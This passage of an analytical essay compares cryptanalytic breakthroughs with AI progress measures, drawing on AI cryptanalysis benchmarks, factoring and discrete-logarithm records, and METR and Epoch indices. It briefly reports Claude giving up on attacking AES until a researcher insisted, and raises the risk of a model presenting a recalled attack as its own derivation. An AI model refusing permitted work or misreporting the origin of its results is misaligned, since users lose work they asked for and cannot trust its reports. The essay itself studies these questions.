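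| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 17% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |

The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the safeguards on those models blocked the work.

The five models together broke 14 full-strength schemes in Tier 2, but only two of these breaks exploited a flaw in the design itself. Ten relied on bugs in the designers' software, which Bernstein's count would ignore, and two relied on gaps in the written specification. The two design flaws were in SpoC, a cipher for small devices, and KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme. As far as the researchers know, nobody had published either flaw before.

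Scoring each task as a win or a loss also hides partial progress. Given sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 Tier 1 tasks, up from 42. It also won 57 weakened or full-strength Tier 2 tasks that it had lost before. In about 49 of those, it had already located the weakness in the shorter run and only needed more time to find a workable method or finish the program. No model had broken SIKE within two hours, but Mythos 5 carried out Castryck and Decru's attack on it in 8.9 hours.

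### What equal effort found

NIST dropped KINDI after the first round, so it is one of the 20 schemes that may have had too little attention. Most schemes of its kind detect tampering by re-encrypting each decrypted message and checking that the result matches what arrived. KINDI's designers skipped this slow step because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relied on the claim that only one encrypted message could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that small changes to the encrypted message can leave the key unchanged, so the claim is false. It recovered the secret key by sending altered messages and observing which ones still worked.

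If the attack holds up, KINDI should count as broken under Bernstein's definition, bringing the dropped schemes to 3 failures out of 20. The 4% in the simpler test above then becomes 10%, so one result from an AI model weakens the evidence against NIST's choices. LIMA, another scheme that NIST dropped, had one of the two specification gaps, and counting it too would give 4 out of 20. Fluri and colleagues report no new flaw of either kind in NIST's 28 picks. The attention hypothesis predicts this pattern, but two schemes aren't many, and the benchmark leaves out the picks that went on to win.

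Researchers have also weakened one of NIST's picks since Bernstein's cutoff. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a series of structural attacks on the codes behind Classic McEliece. The series began in 2024 with a method for telling these codes from random ones in less than exponential time, and reached a quasi-polynomial result by 2026. The German federal office for information security now advises against new deployments of the scheme. As with Anthropic's November algorithm, these attacks don't by themselves show that the smallest keys are easier to attack than AES-128. If somebody shows that they are, the number of failures among NIST's picks will be 11.

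### Did the models remember the attacks?

Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, which may have been described in the models' training data. The researchers barred the models from searching for attacks, but a model could still recall one. While working on the cipher TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". A model that follows such a rule may present a recalled attack as a new derivation.

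The check for this used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on its core appeared in May 2026, and the models' training data ends in January or earlier, where developers disclose a date. The attacker sees the same secret processed under several public settings and must recover it, which is harder with fewer settings. The published method needs about an hour with 15 settings and 33 hours with 11. Four of the six models tested found the secret with more than 15 settings, and two of those four did so with 25, using a trick that isn't in the paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method.

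So the models can construct attacks they haven't seen, though in this case the attacks were weaker than the best human one. Remembering a published attack may even keep a model from finding a better one. Given the published paper on the signature scheme pqsigRM, a model tried the paper's attack, which takes a lot of computation, and missed a forgery that takes much less and that it had found without help. We therefore can't tell from the Tier 1 scores how many of these flaws a model would find in an unfamiliar scheme. The results for SpoC and KINDI are better evidence, because there was no published attack to remember.

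### Old flaws that surface together

The SpoC cipher keeps an internal state that contains the key, and it scrambles that state as it runs. The 128-bit version skips the first scrambling step when the message and its attached data are both empty. An attacker who asks for the encryptions of one empty message and one short message learns the whole state after a single scramble, which anyone can reverse to recover the key. Earlier public attacks worked only on versions with fewer scrambling steps, or needed large amounts of data against the smaller 64-bit version. Two different models found the same two-message attack on the full cipher.

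A plot of the number of operations needed to attack SpoC would show a sudden drop in 2026, from about 2^128 to almost none. The step had been missing from the beginning, so an earlier search could have found the flaw sooner, but the drop would have been just as large. More attention might have produced a weaker attack on HAWK first, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found only part of the flaw in SpoC.

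Searching for flaws has also become possible for people who couldn't do it before. Anthropic writes that the person who guided Mythos Preview to the HAWK attack had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who trained in IT law, used AI to examine a newly published paper on computing with encrypted data. He found a failure on the first day, though the paper had spent three months at a cryptography journal. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, where a language model acting as a hostile reviewer found a bug that human readers had missed in a paper on very short proofs. Neither account includes how often such searches find nothing, so the two cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for published papers.

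As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 neglected schemes have a serious hidden flaw and that human experts have time to examine 10 schemes a year. They find one flaw every two years on average. Then an automated search of all 1,000 schemes finds half of the flaws in a month. The record shows 25 breaks that month, 600 times the old rate, although no scheme has become weaker. If nobody adds new schemes, the experts then find only one flaw every four years on average, because half of the flaws are already public.

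## How does progress look on problems that are never retired?

Some attack problems stay open for decades, whether or not anyone relies on them. Cryptanalysts attack seven-round AES although no product uses fewer than ten rounds, and mathematicians were factoring large numbers long before anyone thought to use them for encryption. The deployment filter doesn't apply to these problems, and researchers report progress as the size of the problem solved or the resources an attack needs, instead of as a label. If breaks look sudden only because of selection and labelling, these records should show steady improvement.

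### Factoring records

An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anybody who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing such numbers as challenges. Each challenge's name includes the number's length, sometimes in decimal digits and sometimes in bits.

| Date | Number | Digits | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1988 | a factor of 11^104 + 1 | 100 | about 330 |
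| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | 426 |
| April 1996 | RSA-130 | 130 | 430 |
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | 512 |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | 663 |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 768 |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 795 |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 829 |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 862 |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 896 |

The dates from 2005 to 2020 come from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by LORIA, a French laboratory whose researchers set several of the records. Katja Grace studied the earlier part of the series in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), alongside chess programs, physics simulations and other software. Over two decades, the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year and computing power had grown ten-thousand-fold. She couldn't tell how much of the progress in factoring came from the growth in computing power. Across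 the six domains, improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. She also found a selection effect in programs for solving logic puzzles, which improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions but much faster in surveys where the test problems were picked afterwards.

Since 2009 the factoring record has grown by only 2.3 digits a year. The ten-year gap before RSA-240 is partly due to a lack of attempts, since a record takes a lot of computing time and nobody is obliged to set one. Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2019 and 2020 records, told UC San Diego that keeping key-size recommendations up to date requires regular records.

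Both factoring records set in September 2026 used an algorithm from around 1990. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the first by factoring RSA-260, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* recounts. AI coding agents helped him move existing software onto graphics processors (GPUs). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the job at about 4,900 GPU-days, or US$414,000, and reports Lu's estimate that he had made the longest stage about ten times cheaper. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to adapt the same software and factored RSA-896 in ten days. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026), Weis said that the algorithm itself had not become significantly faster.

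The second record added ten digits within weeks of the first. Ten digits is about two years of progress at the average rate from 1988 to 2020, and under six years at the slower rate from 2009 to 2020. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

### Why a better algorithm can change only the slope

Modern factoring methods work by finding two squares that differ by a multiple of N, the number to be factored. To factor 1,649, start with 41² − 1,649 = 32 and 43² − 1,649 = 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. So 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. Their roots differ by 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

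The trick works because 32 and 200 contain only the small primes 2 and 5, which makes it easy to combine them into a square. Nearly all the effort in a large factoring job goes into finding numbers like these. The quadratic sieve, the standard method of the 1980s, searches among numbers roughly as large as √N. The number field sieve, which John Pollard proposed in 1988, searches among much smaller numbers, which are more likely to contain only small primes. It has more overhead in return. Leaving out less important terms, and with ln for the natural logarithm, the costs grow as follows:

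- quadratic sieve: exp( (ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2) )
- number field sieve: exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

Mathematicians shorten these to L[1/2, 1] and L[1/3, 1.923]. The first number in the brackets matters most for large N. If it were 1, the number of operations would be exponential in the number of digits, and if it were 0, polynomial. The formulas are good enough for a comparison, though they don't give true operation counts.

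| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2^51 | 2^53 |
| 130 | 2^60 | 2^59 |
| 155 | 2^66 | 2^64 |
| 270 | 2^91 | 2^82 |
| 617 (a 2048-bit key) | 2^146 | 2^117 |

When Pollard had the idea for the number field sieve, the factoring record was about 100 digits, and at that size the new method was no better than the quadratic sieve. It becomes faster somewhere near 130 digits. Between 130 and 155 digits, doubling the computing power adds about four digits with the quadratic sieve and a little over five with the number field sieve. On a chart of records, the change of method appears as a slightly steeper line.

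The same discovery abruptly reduced the work needed to break long keys. By these formulas, it removed about 12 bits of security from a 1024-bit key and 30 from a 2048-bit key, decades before anyone could factor either. So the chart of records is smooth partly because it includes only sizes that people could already factor.

The chart can also hide reductions in computing time. RSA-130 was just one digit longer than RSA-129, but its factorization was the first of these records to use the number field sieve, and it reportedly took only a fraction of the computer time that RSA-129 had needed.

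The formula still works well. It makes RSA-896 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, which took 13.4 GPU-years. That predicts 35 GPU-years, and Weis reported about 30. A 1024-bit number should take about 30 times as much computation as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. The 2,048 GPUs Weis had at his peak would finish in roughly five months, ignoring any trouble with memory. A 2048-bit key is out of reach by this formula, since *New RSA number factored* puts it at about 10^10 times the work of RSA-260. In late November 2026, people on social media claimed that an AI laboratory had broken one, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it, according to NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026).

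A theoretical result from the same week shows how much a growth formula can differ from the computation an attack requires. Nobody has proved that the number field sieve is as fast as its formula predicts. The best proven guarantee for any method was L[1/2, 1], which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance established in 1992. On 25 November, Google published a claimed proof of L[1/3, 105] by its AI system Cogentic, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). Outside mathematicians had not yet checked it. If the proof is right, it is the first improvement to the guarantee in 34 years. But because of the constant 105, the new formula only beats the old one for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits.

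### Forecasts that assumed smooth progress

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, first circulated in 1999, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul based their recommendations on an assumption of smooth progress. They took the 56-bit keys of DES as adequate for 1982 and asked what would be equally adequate later. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months and attackers' budgets every ten years. For factoring, they also assumed that better methods would halve the work every 18 months. Under these assumptions, RSA keys must gain about 1.4 bits of security a year.

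| Year | RSA key they considered adequate | Largest number factored by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 952 bits | 512 bits |
| 2010 | 1,369 bits | 768 bits |
| 2020 | 1,881 bits | 829 bits |

The two columns measure different things, because an adequate key should stay well ahead of the record. DES allows a rough test. Lenstra and Verheul considered DES adequate until 1982, and the first public break of a DES key came 15 years later, in 1997. They considered 1024-bit RSA keys adequate until 2002, so the same delay would have produced a public break around 2017. In 2000, Richard Brent got almost the same answer by another method. He noticed that the cube root of the record's number of digits had been growing linearly, and extended the line to reach 1,024 bits in 2018. His line also predicts the date of the RSA-768 factorization to within about a month. But it puts a 270-digit record in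 2014, twelve years too early, and nobody has yet publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA number.

Both forecasts failed because progress slowed down. Factoring RSA-768 took about 2,000 years of computing on a single processor core. RSA-240 took about 900, although the formula makes it 2.25 times as hard. Better methods and faster cores had therefore cut the computing time for a problem of given difficulty by a factor of five in ten years. Lenstra and Verheul had expected better methods alone to cut it by a factor of about 100. RSA-250, factored three months after RSA-240, took about 2,700 core-years, close to what the formula predicts from RSA-240.

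Anyone who followed their advice would have used longer keys than factoring made necessary. But RSA can also be attacked without factoring. In September 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy described an attack on "textbook" RSA, which applies the private key to any number it receives without first adding fixed padding. The attacker sends the key's owner a huge number of chosen values and uses the answers to work out the results for other values. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the computation needed falls from 2^80 to 2^65 for a 1024-bit key and from 2^112 to 2^90 for a 2048-bit key, if the findings survive peer review.

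Two months later, Google DeepMind's agents and researchers from the same two cities extended this work, showing that padding doesn't protect a signature if the attacker controls about half of the padded block. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 1,600-fold improvement, or nearly 11 bits, over the best earlier attack on 1024-bit keys. The agents also reduced the work of factoring each further 1024-bit key about 30-fold, once an attacker has done the shared work for a batch. As with SIKE's extra points, the textbook attack exploits information that the famous problem leaves out. Such attacks don't change the factoring record, but users of the scheme may still lose 15 or 22 bits of security.

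### Lattices, a few bits at a time

In 2010 Richard Lindner and Chris Peikert proposed encryption with lattices of dimension 256, which they thought would take about 2^150 operations to break. That estimate is now far too high. Bernstein writes in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) that the reduction came from many papers that each removed a few bits, not from any single paper. Designers moved to larger dimensions in response. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, a descendant of the 2010 scheme, uses dimension 640.

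The 2^(0.292β) estimate used for HAWK has a history of this kind. It assumes that the attacker searches the β dimensions by sieving, a method that combines long vectors in pairs to get shorter ones. Researchers kept finding faster ways to pick the pairs:

| Year | Estimate | Cost at β = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 2^(0.415β) | 2^166 |
| 2011 | 2^(0.384β) | 2^154 |
| 2013 | 2^(0.378β) | 2^151 |
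| 2015 | 2^(0.337β) | 2^135 |
| 2015 | 2^(0.311β) | 2^124 |
| 2015 | 2^(0.298β) | 2^119 |
| 2016 | 2^(0.292β) | 2^117 |

The computation required fell by 49 bits in eight years. The steps were bigger than the ones Bernstein describes, but even the largest accounts for only 16 bits, about a third of the total. Until about 2018 an older method was faster than sieving at the dimensions people could search, so for most of this period the improvements had no effect on practical records. Sieving started to matter when problems became large enough, as the number field sieve did.

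Since then the steps have been smaller. Bernstein lists general attack speed-ups from October and December 2025, each claimed to remove a few bits of security. *On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, from February 2026, claims to remove a few more from ML-KEM by using the structure of its lattices. Bernstein was campaigning at the time against a proposal to use ML-KEM without an older scheme as a backup, so he had a reason to emphasise the loss of security, but his claim that it happened gradually is easy to check against the dates.

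Special lattices have proved more vulnerable to attack. Bernstein cites a 2009 system by Craig Gentry for computing on encrypted data, which uses more tightly structured lattices than ML-KEM does. With the usual choice of structure, a quantum computer could break Gentry's system in polynomial time. Anthropic's November algorithm also relies on structure, so general lattice attacks are a poor guide to how quickly a structured scheme might be broken.

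### Seven rounds of AES and thirteen of LEA

Attacking seven rounds of AES with a 128-bit key took about 2^110 operations in 2010. Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced this to 2^99 in 2013 with an attack that builds an enormous table in advance. At one stage, the attacker has to look up each of 256 possible values in the table.

Claude Mythos Preview removed the need to guess among 256 values by finding a way to compute a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that each fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the model also had to save time elsewhere. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones (7.6 to 9.6 bits), depending on how one counts. At the rate of progress from 2010 to 2013, that gain would have taken less than three years, but it came 13 years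 later.

The same model made far more progress against LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in about an hour on a desktop computer. Even a fast desktop can't do much more than 2^46 simple operations in an hour, so the work fell by a factor of at least 2^40. Anthropic describes the result as preliminary, but the attack recovers randomly chosen keys.

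A chart of the number of rounds broken would show no progress on LEA, because cryptanalysts had already found a statistical pattern that reaches 17 rounds, though detecting it takes about 2^118 messages. The new attack greatly reduces the work needed to break 13 rounds and makes an attack on them practical, but the full cipher is as secure as before.

Anthropic's other results vary just as much. Attacking six rounds of Serpent used to take more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions, and anybody can run the new attack. The gains against Salsa20, SHA-1 and the hash function Poseidon were each less than tenfold (3.3 bits). The small gains on AES and SHA-1 and the large one on LEA are what one would expect if heavily studied designs have fewer easy improvements left. Six results are too few to establish this, and Anthropic doesn't say how many ciphers the model attacked without success.

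Even large gains on reduced versions rarely reach the full cipher. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Jean-Philippe Aumasson reviewed about twenty years of attacks on ciphers and hash functions. He argued that progress slows once specialists have studied a design for some years, and that designs that survive that long are very rarely broken. AES-128 fits this pattern well. The number of rounds broken, which is the best practical measure of progress, has stayed at seven since about 2000. Aumasson concluded that many designs have unnecessary rounds that slow them down, and he proposed cutting AES-128 from 10 rounds to 9, the cipher ChaCha from 20 to 8, and the hash function SHA-3 from 24 to 10.

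MD5 and SHA-1 are exceptions, since each had been public for at least ten years when Wang's teams broke it. Both date from the first half of the 1990s, when designers knew much less about how hash functions fail. Aumasson's argument also depends on cryptanalysis continuing at its past pace, and the LEA result is a reason to wait before removing rounds from a less-studied cipher.

### The discrete logarithm jump of 2013

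The best evidence that long-running problems can be broken suddenly comes from discrete logarithms. The attacker knows g and h = g^x and has to find x. This is easy with ordinary numbers, so cryptographers use finite fields, where results wrap around. The field GF(2^n) contains polynomials of degree below n whose coefficients are 0 or 1. The coefficients wrap around at 2, the characteristic of the field. Other fields use whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, which is their characteristic.

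Don Coppersmith found an attack on GF(2^n) in 1984 whose cost has the form L[1/3, c], with the size of the field in place of N. For almost thirty years researchers improved the constant c but not the 1/3. The record field size was 401 bits in 1992, 607 in 2002, 613 in 2005 and 619 in December 2012. The LORIA team that set the 2012 record notes that it beat the old one by almost the smallest possible amount but needed only a day. The record had hardly moved for ten years mainly because nobody had tried very hard to break it.

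Then two competing teams, one of them Antoine Joux working alone, began to announce results every few weeks:

| Date | Largest field of characteristic 2 |
| --- | --- |
| December 2012 | 619 bits |
| February 2013 | 1,778 bits, then 1,971 |
| March 2013 | 4,080 bits |
| April 2013 | 6,120 bits |
| May 2013 | 6,168 bits |
| January 2014 | 9,234 bits |
| July 2019 | 30,750 bits |

The older attacks resemble factoring. The attacker chooses a base of low-degree polynomials and searches for equations that connect them by finding larger polynomials that happen to split into members of the base. Solving the equations gives the logarithm of every polynomial in the base. The attacker then rewrites h as a product of smaller and smaller polynomials until only members of the base remain.

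In 2013 both teams used an identity to remove most of the luck. In a field with q elements, X^q − X is the product of (X − a) over every element a. With q = 3, X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2) once the coefficients wrap around at 3. This polynomial splits completely however large q is, and the attacker can substitute other expressions for X to get many more that split. The teams also chose a description of the field in which X^q equals a ratio of two low-degree polynomials. That keeps the other side of each equation small, so it splits fairly often too. Equations that had taken months of searching could then be found with very little computation.

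Joux's version reduced the running time to about L[1/4] in February. In June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé applied the same idea to the rewriting of h. They could replace a polynomial with others of at most half its degree in polynomial time. A polynomial of degree 64 needs six halvings to reach degree 1, and one of degree 128 needs only seven. Each halving multiplies the number of polynomials by a power of q, so the total grows roughly as n^(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. The growth rate, unchanged since 1984, had changed twice in five months.

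The progress here includes a large discontinuity by the AI Impacts method. The record grew by about 11 bits a year from 1992 to 2012, and then Joux's first result added 1,159 bits in two months, or about 108 years of progress at that rate. This exaggerates the jump somewhat, because the teams chose sizes that suited the new method, such as 1,778 = 14 × 127. For prime n alone, the record rose from 619 to 809 bits in April 2013, which was about 17 years early and a moderate discontinuity. The LORIA team set that record with an improved version of the older attack.

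The effect on schemes came later than the change in the growth rate. Several designers had built encryption on elliptic curves whose security depended on these fields. An analysis in 2013 found that the new algorithms left one of these curves at 128 bits of security and reduced another from 128 to about 95. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel made the methods far more practical. They reduced the first curve to 59 bits and broke the second completely, using about six core-years of computing.

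Neither the deployment filter nor the word "broken" can explain this fall, because researchers had been publishing dated records in a fixed unit since long before it happened. More attention to the problem might have made the fall more gradual. Joux had published a smaller improvement in December 2012, and the rival team independently found much of the same method, which suggests the necessary ideas were already available. But the identity is centuries old, and it is hard to imagine anyone using it to gain only two or three bits.

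At the Black Hat conference in August 2013, security consultants warned of a small but definite chance that RSA would be unusable within four or five years. Thirteen years later, the factoring record still depends on the number field sieve. The 2013 methods need a small characteristic, and neither factoring nor fields of large prime characteristic offer anything similar. Green argues on Cryptography Engineering that designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle, while public-key schemes need a convenient mathematical structure. If he is right, jumps like the one in 2013 are more likely in public-key cryptography than in ciphers such as AES.

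### Problems that became famous by surviving

Long-running problems have their own selection bias, which makes progress look smoother than it is. A problem can build up a forty-year series of records only if nobody solves it in the meantime.

Suppose cryptographers propose 100 hard problems and each has a 3% chance of collapsing in any year. After 40 years, about 30 are left. Those 30 have long records of gradual progress, and textbooks use them as examples of how cryptanalysis progresses. Anybody who studied only them would conclude that problems never collapse, even though about 70 of the original 100 did.

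In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem that hid messages in the sum of a chosen set of numbers. Adi Shamir broke it in polynomial time in 1982, and attacks on most of its variants followed within a few years. Four years is too short to show a trend, so nobody plots knapsack records beside factoring records.

A cipher's reputation may also keep people from looking for large improvements. When Anthropic first asked Claude to attack AES, Claude gave up, responding that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It made progress only after a researcher insisted. Human cryptanalysts who need to publish have at least as much reason to avoid a target with that reputation.

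A fairer sample would start from the problems designers were using at an early date. By the early 1980s, public-key schemes relied on factoring, discrete logarithms modulo a prime, discrete logarithms in GF(2^n), error-correcting codes and knapsacks. Knapsacks collapsed in 1982 and discrete logarithms in GF(2^n) in 2013, while the other three have survived. Adding up the years each problem was exposed to attack gives about 180, so two collapses amount to a rate of about 1% per problem per year. With only two collapses, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and a complete list would add many minor proposals from the same period that were broken almost at once.

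## Are measures of AI progress free of the same selection?

Two collapses among five problems are too few to show how often algorithms improve in jumps, and cryptographers had picked all five because they looked hard. Most problems in computing, such as sorting a list, were not designed to resist solution. If progress on those problems also comes in large steps, the jumps in cryptanalysis may need no special explanation. People also compare cryptanalysis with AI capabilities, which charts usually show as a smooth upward curve. Each comparison is fair only if the cases on both sides were chosen and scored in similar ways.

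### Algorithms from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took their problems from textbooks. They picked 11 subfields, including cryptography, that are common in the courses of 20 leading universities. They then chose one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper dealt with it. This gave 113 problems, each with a "family" of algorithms that solve it exactly.

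A new algorithm counts as an improvement if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the input, n. One of the problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, its history looks like this in powers of two:

| Date | Growth | Steps for a million numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | n³ | 2^60 |
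| within two years | n² | 2^40 |
| within two years | n log n | 2^24 |
| 1982 | n | 2^20 |

The work fell by 40 bits in five years, and then progress stopped, because any method has to read each number at least once.

Just under half of the algorithm families have hardly improved. About 14%, or roughly 15 families, improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, for example when somebody replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. The median family improved by 15% a year for inputs of a million items. Hardware got faster smoothly over the same decades, while improvements in algorithms were "large, but infrequent". The average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm.

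The deployment filter doesn't apply here, since textbook authors don't drop a problem when somebody solves it faster. But the scoring favours jumps. Only a change in the growth rate counts, so work that makes an algorithm ten times faster at every input size isn't counted. In calculating rates of improvement, Sherry and Thompson also count no improvement when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because both are too slow for large inputs. By that rule, the attack on SIKE would count as a transformation, but the attack on HAWK and eight years of faster lattice sieving would not count as progress.

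The study also reports that, from 1940 to 2019, the chance that a problem's best algorithm improved from cubic to quadratic growth was 1.55% a year, and from quadratic to linear 0.5%. These rates are close to the 1% a year at which the public-key problems of the early 1980s collapsed, although those collapses were far bigger events.

Problems that start out exponential have a worse record. They make up 31% of the families, so if all the transformed families came from this group, nearly half of the group was transformed. That share exaggerates the danger to a serious scheme, because the first algorithm in a family is often brute force that nobody has yet tried to beat. For instance, the obvious method for building an optimal search tree takes exponential time, and two papers in 1971 reduced that to cubic and then to almost linear time. When a cipher has come through a competition, people have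 already tried to beat brute force.

### Technologies that looked abrupt

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps in technological progress. People suggested about ninety technologies in response to questions on Facebook and Quora and to a bounty, and the researchers searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Among measurements with available data, they then chose those most likely to show a discontinuity. AI Impacts warns that this skews the collection heavily towards large jumps.

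Even so, nearly half of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more. The other 20 had at least one, and 15 of those had one of a century or more. There were 88 discontinuities in total, of which only 20 were robust. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and Grace (2020) counts five more that produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. AI Impacts treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar technologies.

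On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. A single paper accounted for all of SIKE's loss of security and about half of MD5's. The famous breaks therefore look abrupt even compared with technologies that people had suggested as examples of abrupt progress, though three or four schemes are a very small sample.

Whether a trend showed a discontinuity depended heavily on what was measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per kilogram of explosive, but they don't clearly show up as a jump in energy per dollar. Discontinuities appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that track one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of the six that are closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day. Neither of those two was large. The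 record field size for discrete logarithms also tracks one feature. It jumped in February 2013, while the curves that relied on such fields lost their security in stages over the following year.

The survey includes two trends in AI. The rating of the best chess program had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had none in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet won a contest so decisively that many people date the current AI boom from it. This second finding is weaker, because AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of contest results.

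### An index of many tests

For recent AI models, the broadest running record is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

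A program looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to be run on every test, because models that were run on two tests show how the tests compare in difficulty. When all models score close to 100% on an old test, a harder one can replace it without breaking the series.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give these values for leading models:

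| Model | Released | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year before o1 and by about 14 a year afterwards. As with the number field sieve, the rate of progress changed without a sudden jump. The gain since o1 took 1.75 years and would have taken 2.6 at the old rate, so it came less than a year early. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes the pace changes on a single date, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

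Scores on a single test can jump even when a capability index rises steadily. Take two invented tests with a difficulty of 150, one with a slope of 0.1 and the other with a slope of 0.5. As the best model's capability rises from 140 to 160, its score goes from 27% to 73% on the first test and from under 1% to over 99% on the second. At a steady 14 points a year, this rise takes about 17 months. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark and expects tests with steep curves to saturate quickly.

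The reverse is also a problem, since one test out of 41 can jump without moving the index much. The same would happen in cryptanalysis with an average of the attack costs of all 69 post-quantum submissions. The break of SIKE, a fall of at least 65 bits, could lower that average by as little as one bit. Single benchmarks also vary in how closely they follow the index. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, but it warns that the estimates use few observations and suffer from selection. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI tests frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchy.

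Unlike security in bits, the index has no natural unit. The forum post *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the statistical model fixes the spacing of the scale, and going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. Rescaling the index could make smooth progress look like a sudden jump.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR times experts on each task, fits a curve of each model's chance of success against the experts' time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. It sorts tasks by how long they take people, so it can include tasks that current models already complete.

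The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction that March cut recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Growth has sped up, but METR hasn't reported a jump as sudden as the break of SIKE.

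It would be hard for METR's time-horizon chart to show a discontinuity. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a fast-growing series needs a larger jump to reach the same number of years. When SHA-1 was losing 1.1 bits a year, a single result that removed 12 bits, a factor of about 4,000, would have been nearly eleven years of progress. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the same factor is only seven years. A ten-year jump would have to multiply the horizon by about 140,000, for example from one hour to some seventy years of full-time work. METR's tasks are not nearly that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR lists Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", so a model far beyond that level would get much the same entry.

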